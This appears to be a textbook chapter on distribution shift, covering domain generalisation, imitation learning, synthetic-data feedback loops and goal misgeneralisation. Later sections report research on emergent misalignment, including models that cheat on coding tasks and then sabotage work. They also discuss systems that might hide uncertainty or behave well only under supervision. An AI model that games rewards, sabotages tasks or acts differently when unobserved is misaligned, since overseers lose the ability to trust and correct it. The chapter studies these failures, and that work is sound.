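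Many training methods are meant to prepare a model for a new distribution by using differences between several source distributions, or domains. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight such methods with ERM on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, using the same architectures, data augmentation and number of trials to find good hyperparameter settings for each method. In every experiment, they tested on a domain left out of training.

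The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domain under three ways of choosing settings. CORAL and MMD make the distributions of a network's features similar across domains.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | Best rival | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 66.0% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 62.9% |
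| Labelled examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 69.2% |

No other method beat ERM by more than a point on average, while the choice of settings alone changed ERM's accuracy by five points. Choosing settings by holding out whole domains gave the worst results here, although it suits problems where the test domain is a random draw from a population of domains. One likely reason is the small number of domains. A dataset with four domains leaves three for training, and three held-out domains give a very noisy estimate of performance on a new domain.

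Invariant risk minimisation did much better than ERM in one case, a version of MNIST in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. When labelled test-domain examples were used to choose the settings, its accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ERM. Without those examples, the two methods scored 51.8% and 52.0%, close to guessing. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore find a better rule, but that rule could not be identified from the source data alone.

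*WILDS* (2020) reached a similar conclusion on shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals and new wildlife cameras. CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with larger errors, did not improve on ERM overall and sometimes did much worse. The exception was CivilComments, a collection of online comments, where these methods helped but did not close the gap between source and target performance. The shift there is a change in how common each group is, so the source already contains labelled examples of the groups that matter on the target. A method is more likely to outperform ERM when the type of shift is known in advance, which fits the results on rare groups, where weighting helped small models and plain ERM was not enough.

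*ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM's training length, validation split, starting weights and regularisation. It reports gains of over 5% on earlier ERM baselines with ResNet-50 and over 15% with a larger network. It also reports better results than every published competing method on the DomainBed datasets, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced. The competing methods rely on assumptions about what stays the same across domains, and these benchmarks may not satisfy them, so the results don't prove that ERM is the best possible method under shift.

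### Web-scale pretraining

Starting weights affect accuracy under shift because they usually come from pretraining on other data. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet raised both source and target accuracy. On satellite images and rebuilt CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned models fell on the same line relating source to target accuracy as models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, they fell on a different line, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from more viewpoints than the training cameras do.

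When ImageNet classifiers were applied to CIFAR-10 without any training on it, their accuracies on the original and rebuilt test sets followed a line closer to equal accuracy than those of models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting the source distribution, which is how mismatch error arises. The remaining drop is unlikely to be an increase in Bayes risk, because people do about equally well on both test sets.

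Pretraining on web data also makes performance under shift harder to interpret, because the data may already contain examples from the test distribution. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, classifies a new image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. It does far better than ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, but this may be partly because drawings are common on the web and rare in ImageNet.

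In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every training image that was more similar to a test drawing than any ImageNet image was, a total of 8.3 million out of about 200 million. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Near copies of the test images were therefore not the main cause of CLIP's advantage on the drawings.

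Other drawings had stayed in the training data, however. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. With it, they found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a training set pruned by the earlier method. They then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned test sets.

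| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having renditions in its source data. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the classifier was imperfect and a few per cent of the images it labelled as photographs were probably something else.

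The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP needed drawings in its training data, though not a close match for each test drawing. Adding drawings changes the source distribution, which moves the best source rule closer to the best target rule and reduces mismatch error. Any learner would benefit from target-like data in this way. The stronger claim for pretraining is that a large and varied collection of photographs leads to a rule that also works on drawings.

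The evidence for that claim is modest. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But on most rendition test sets, models trained only on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random samples of the same size, and this ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold at larger scales, but this is an extrapolation to the much larger datasets that current models train on.

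An experiment to separate the explanations would keep the number of training images fixed and vary which drawings they include:

- no drawings at all,
- drawings of some objects but not of those in the test,
- drawings of all objects, including those in the test.

Pretraining would be reducing mismatch error without target data if a model trained without drawings came close to the accuracy on drawings of one trained with all of them as the training photographs became more numerous and varied. If the model needed drawings of other objects but could combine their style with photographs of the test objects, it would need only partial coverage of the target. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) left open whether a model could recognise a drawing of a dog after seeing drawings of cats and photographs of dogs. If only drawings of the test objects helped, pretraining would mainly be adding target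 data to the source data. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to compare the models at equal accuracy on photographs and retrain each one from scratch on data whose contents they know.

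## AI systems whose deployment differs from their training

In every shift described so far, the target distribution did not depend on the rule the learner returned. A market sells the same papayas whether or not the newcomer predicts their taste correctly. But when a program steers a car or writes text word by word, each output affects its later inputs. The program can therefore face a new distribution even if the world has not changed since training.

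### How an imitator's errors compound

Imitation learning trains a program on records of an expert at work. Each example pairs a state, such as the view through a windscreen, with the action the expert took. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, runs ERM on these pairs, and the rule it returns is called a policy. Ross and Bagnell point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that this breaks the i.i.d. assumption, because the policy is trained on states the expert reached but then acts in states it reached itself.

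Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, averaged over the T steps. If later states did not depend on earlier actions, the errors would add at most εT to the total cost. When they do depend on them, one error can take the policy to states that no demonstration covers, and the bound is larger:

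- Until its first error, the policy is in the same states as the expert would be.
- By the union bound, the probability of at least one error by any given step is at most εT.
- After an error, every step may cost up to 1 more than it would have cost the expert.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT at each step and εT² over the whole task. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound for the whole task is 1 instead of 0.01.

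If errors are equally likely at every step, half the task remains on average after the first one, so the worst-case cost is about 0.5. The cost reaches the full bound if all the errors fall on the first step, because the policy then fails at the start of 1% of runs and incurs a cost of 100 each time. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that the bound is tight.

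The same thing can happen when a model learns to continue correct sequences and then has to continue its own output. Suppose each symbol in a sequence should repeat the one before, and a predictor miscopies the previous symbol once in 10,000 times. When it runs on its own output, one copying error makes every later symbol wrong until a second error undoes it. Over 100 symbols it produces about 0.5 wrong symbols on average, compared with 0.01 when it is given the correct previous symbol each time. As with other shifts, a test on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the higher error rate.

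Despite the T², the number of demonstrations an imitator needs grows only in proportion to T. We can treat each whole demonstration as one example and write p for the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The extra loss is then at most pT. If the class contains |Π| policies, including the expert's, the earlier bound for finite classes gives p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n after n demonstrations, so the extra loss is at most T ln(|Π|/δ)/n. If the total loss of a run has a fixed limit, such as one point for a crash, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with T.

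*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves results of this kind. In its experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the task. But if no policy in the class matches the expert, ε stays above zero no matter how many demonstrations there are, and the remaining errors can still compound.

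### Collecting labels where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues reduce the mismatch by collecting training data in the states that the policy reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
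4. Retrain on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, one of the policies has a low error rate ε on the states it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If a car drifts towards the verge and an expert could bring it back at a cost of 3, then u = 3. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.03 instead of 1.

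If the wrong action takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for behaviour cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also finds that querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case. A small ε may also be harder to achieve with DAgger, because one policy has to match the expert both on the normal route and while recovering from mistakes. A policy class with no approximation error on the expert's states may have some on this wider set.

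### Learning when to stop

DAgger needs an expert who can label states from deployment with actions. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that has only recordings of the expert in deployment, which show states but not actions. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The effects of actions may also differ arbitrarily from those in training, as when a car trained on dry roads has to drive on ice.

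The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new environment it must perform almost as well as the expert until it stops. This setup extends PQ learning, in which a learner may abstain on single inputs, to sequences of actions. Running a separate PQ learner at each step would work, but the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

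SeqRejectron avoids this by evaluating whole runs. It keeps every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations, then picks one to act and a few others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the acting policy. It can fail if the expert would depart from the acting policy before any validator does.

If the expert's policy and K validators were all drawn at random from one distribution, the chance that the expert's policy would depart before all the validators would be at most 1/(K + 1), by symmetry. The minimax theorem from game theory extends this bound to any expert in the class, if the algorithm draws the validators from a suitable distribution. About 100 validators therefore keep the average risk near 1% on the recorded runs, however many steps a run has. With n demonstrations and n recordings, the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of a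 run's maximum cost) both fall roughly as √(ln|Π|/n).

Stopping is not always safe, since a car may stop where no driver could recover. The paper therefore also bounds the total cost when the expert takes over at the stopping point. If the expert's actions are partly random, the learner can need on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples to keep both rates below ε, compared with 1/ε² if the expert always takes the same action in a given situation.

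### Training on a model's own output

A deployed model can also change the data its successors learn from. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) study a setting where the learner receives n new inputs from an unchanged distribution in each round. Each label comes from the previous round's model with probability α and is otherwise correct, and the learner cannot tell which labels came from the model. It then retrains on all the data so far.

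Repeated ERM can stall when α exceeds 1/2. An input that makes up a share 1/n of the distribution is missing from the first sample with probability about 37%, and the first model may then label it wrongly. While it does, each new label for that input is wrong with probability α, and ERM picks the majority label. If α is above 1/2, the wrong labels become the majority and remain so forever with probability 2α − 1, which is 20% for α = 0.6. If α is below 1/2, the correct labels eventually become the majority, and after that the model's own labels are correct too.

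The learner causes this mismatch error itself. Wherever the old model is wrong, most of the new labels are also wrong, so the rule that fits them best repeats the mistake. But the mistake in this example affects only a fraction 1/n of inputs, and the theorem guarantees an error of at least (2α − 1)/(8n), so it does not predict a collapse.

If the learner estimates a mean by pooling all rounds equally, the variance of the estimate after t rounds falls as 1/t when α is below 1/2, but only as 1/√t when α = 0.75. If every example after the first round is synthetic (α = 1), the variance rises to 1.64 times that of the first round alone, so the learner would do better using only the first round.

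Amin and colleagues prove that two other algorithms can learn any class of finite VC dimension, for any α below 1. One occasionally releases a model that labels at random. The labels collected in the next round are then correct with probability 1 − α/2, which is above one half, so the learner can train on those rounds alone. The other uses labels that contradict the previous model, which must be correct because they cannot have come from that model. These labels show where the previous model is wrong, so the learner can correct it there. After t rounds, this algorithm's error is of order √(d/((1 − α)nt)), up to logarithmic factors.

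Both results assume that some rule in the class is perfect and that the inputs are natural, and neither limits computing time. Using the second algorithm also requires knowing α and the model that produced the synthetic labels. The algorithm would be hard to apply to text on the web, which comes from many models, usually without a record of which one produced it.

### Two goals with the same training loss

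An agent can also keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

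"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level. An agent that pursues either goal perfectly has no excess source risk, so its estimation error on the source is zero, and more levels of the same kind would not distinguish the two goals. On the new levels, the agent that pursues the coin has no mismatch error, while the agent that heads for the right-hand end has a lot. This is underspecification, as with retrained image classifiers that perform equally well on the source, but here the agents pursue different goals. A few training levels with the coin elsewhere would distinguish them, provided the designers thought to include such levels.

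When several solutions fit the data, training may favour the simplest. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make this precise for Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to regions of a network's parameters after n examples. Let u be a simple but misaligned solution and v a complex but aligned one. Write ℓ for a solution's average loss and c for its complexity (a measure called the local learning coefficient). To leading order, the log-odds in favour of u are

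n·[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + [c(v) − c(u)]·ln n.

If the aligned solution has a loss 0.001 lower but a complexity 10 higher, the simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 117,000, after which the aligned solution is more probable. When the losses are equal, as in CoinRun, the first term is zero and more data strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. The formula does not determine which of two goals is simpler. It also describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may choose solutions differently.

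### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs very different from the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

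The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code caused the effect. The original training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests", and the model partly learned the broad one.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, even in models with half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced it to internal features associated with malicious characters, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

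MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) showed that misalignment can arise without deliberately harmful data. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but much of the misalignment remained when it acted as an agent. Testing the model only on conversations would therefore have underestimated its misalignment.

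### Whether alignment generalises as well as capability

A model that reasons well in training usually reasons fairly well elsewhere. Some people expect aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves the aims its trainers intended, to carry over in the same way. The argument against this expectation has three premises.

**Flaws in training do more damage to a model's goals than to its abilities, because almost any training task rewards capability but few reward alignment.** A model still learns to program in a coding environment with a bug, and even deceiving a grader takes skill, but if raters prefer flattery to honesty, the model learns to flatter. However, models learn a great deal about what people want from the human text used in pretraining, so later training may only have to select behaviour that is already available. Training on a few hundred examples has reversed emergent misalignment,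 which fits this view. But the selected behaviour can be limited to the setting in which it was trained, as the failure of chat training to carry over to agentic tasks suggests.

**Simplicity bias favours capability.** The world is regular, so a short program that predicts it well must contain a fairly accurate model of it, which remains useful in new situations. The simplest program that scores well on human feedback need not share the trainers' values, because it can score even better by exploiting flaws in the feedback. However, if a model already represents what users want, "do what the user wants" may be a short rule, shorter than one that lists when to do something else. As with "grue", what counts as simple depends on the available concepts. No experiment cited here measures which goal is simpler inside a large network, so this premise is plausible but unproven.

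**A model tends to correct its flawed abilities but not its flawed goals.** Suppose unrepresentative exercises teach a model that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When its simulation of a bridge gives absurd results, it has a reason to find the mistake. A model that has learned to make users dependent on it has no similar reason to change, because it judges its goals by those same goals. People treat the traits they evolved in a similar way. They try to calm their nerves before an exam because nerves get in the way of what they want, but few are troubled that contraception separates sex from reproduction.

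One reply to this last premise is that trainers can supply the missing signal, much as the expert does in DAgger, though they must be able to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. Another is that a model whose goal is to do what its trainers intend has a reason to seek correction, but training must already have instilled that goal. Abilities do not always correct themselves either, since a model trained by behaviour cloning gets no feedback when it leaves the expert's path.

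The third premise is the strongest because it identifies a difference in the source of the target labels. Failed programs and collapsed bridges provide labels for abilities without any work by the trainers, whereas only people can provide labels for human values. This is a good reason to expect flawed goals to last longer than flawed abilities, but it does not show that aligned behaviour generalises worse in the first place. Emergent misalignment does not answer that question either. It shows that a disposition can spread well beyond its training data, which could also help if the disposition were good.

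### Bias and variance within a single model

A separate question is whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies this by splitting a model's error into squared bias and variance. The researchers give one trained model the same task at least 30 times, varying the random seed and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Bias and variance here measure something different from approximation and estimation error, despite the similar names.

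| Quantity | What varies | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Nothing | Best rule in H and best possible rule |
| Estimation error | Training sample | Learned rule and best rule in H |
| Bias in *The Hot Mess of AI* | Nothing, after averaging | One model's average answer and the correct answer |
| Variance in *The Hot Mess of AI* | Seed and prompt | One model's single answers and its average answer |

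Here, if an unlucky training sample leads a model to give the same wrong answer every time, its estimation error counts as bias. Much of the approximation error counts as variance when a model is too small to solve a problem and gives different answers each time, and more training data would not necessarily reduce this variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". This share rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every task and frontier model they measured. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so they also compared attempts at the same question, and found that longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones even though their accuracy was about the same.

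Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Part of any such rise can come from how incoherence is calculated. In the coding benchmark, a model either passes or fails each software test. If it passes a test with probability p, its squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the squared error, is p. Improving from 30% to 70% on that test therefore raises incoherence from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the model has become more reliable.

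Another experiment links these results to compounding error. In it, networks trained to copy the steps of an optimisation algorithm ran on their own outputs. Incoherence rose as a run went on, and as network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo.

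Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also state that their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the training objective, and they worry that bias would come to dominate if there were one. An agent that always runs past the coin to the end of the level fails in the same way every time, so its error is nearly all bias. The results are therefore weak evidence about goal misgeneralisation.

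### Combining generalisation with caution

Training data can leave ambiguities that no learning algorithm can resolve. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that is always clear, and then finds a vase in its way. Its training data are equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or unimportant, though its owner could resolve the ambiguity by answering one question.

Some researchers therefore accept that shift is inevitable and aim to train systems that recognise unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously, by asking for help, falling back on a safe action or quitting. They have developed an algorithm that can consult a mentor. Under the theorem's assumptions, its performance approaches the mentor's while the rate of questions falls to zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Researchers have also told language-model agents in the prompt that they could quit,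 and should do so if they could not rule out harm. This raised safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

Recognising the situations that call for caution is harder. In CoinRun and a similar maze game, sophisticated detectors of unusual inputs failed to detect the shifts that expose a wrong goal. A simple rule worked better, in which the agent asks for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it. This rule works only if the agent fails visibly, and by then the agent may already have made an irreversible mistake.

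A misaligned system might also hide its uncertainty, or behave well only while it is supervised. In the second case, the move from supervised to unsupervised operation is itself a distribution shift, and tests under supervision cannot sample how the system behaves without it. The agenda therefore treats caution as something to instil during training and does not rely on it to catch systems that are already misaligned.
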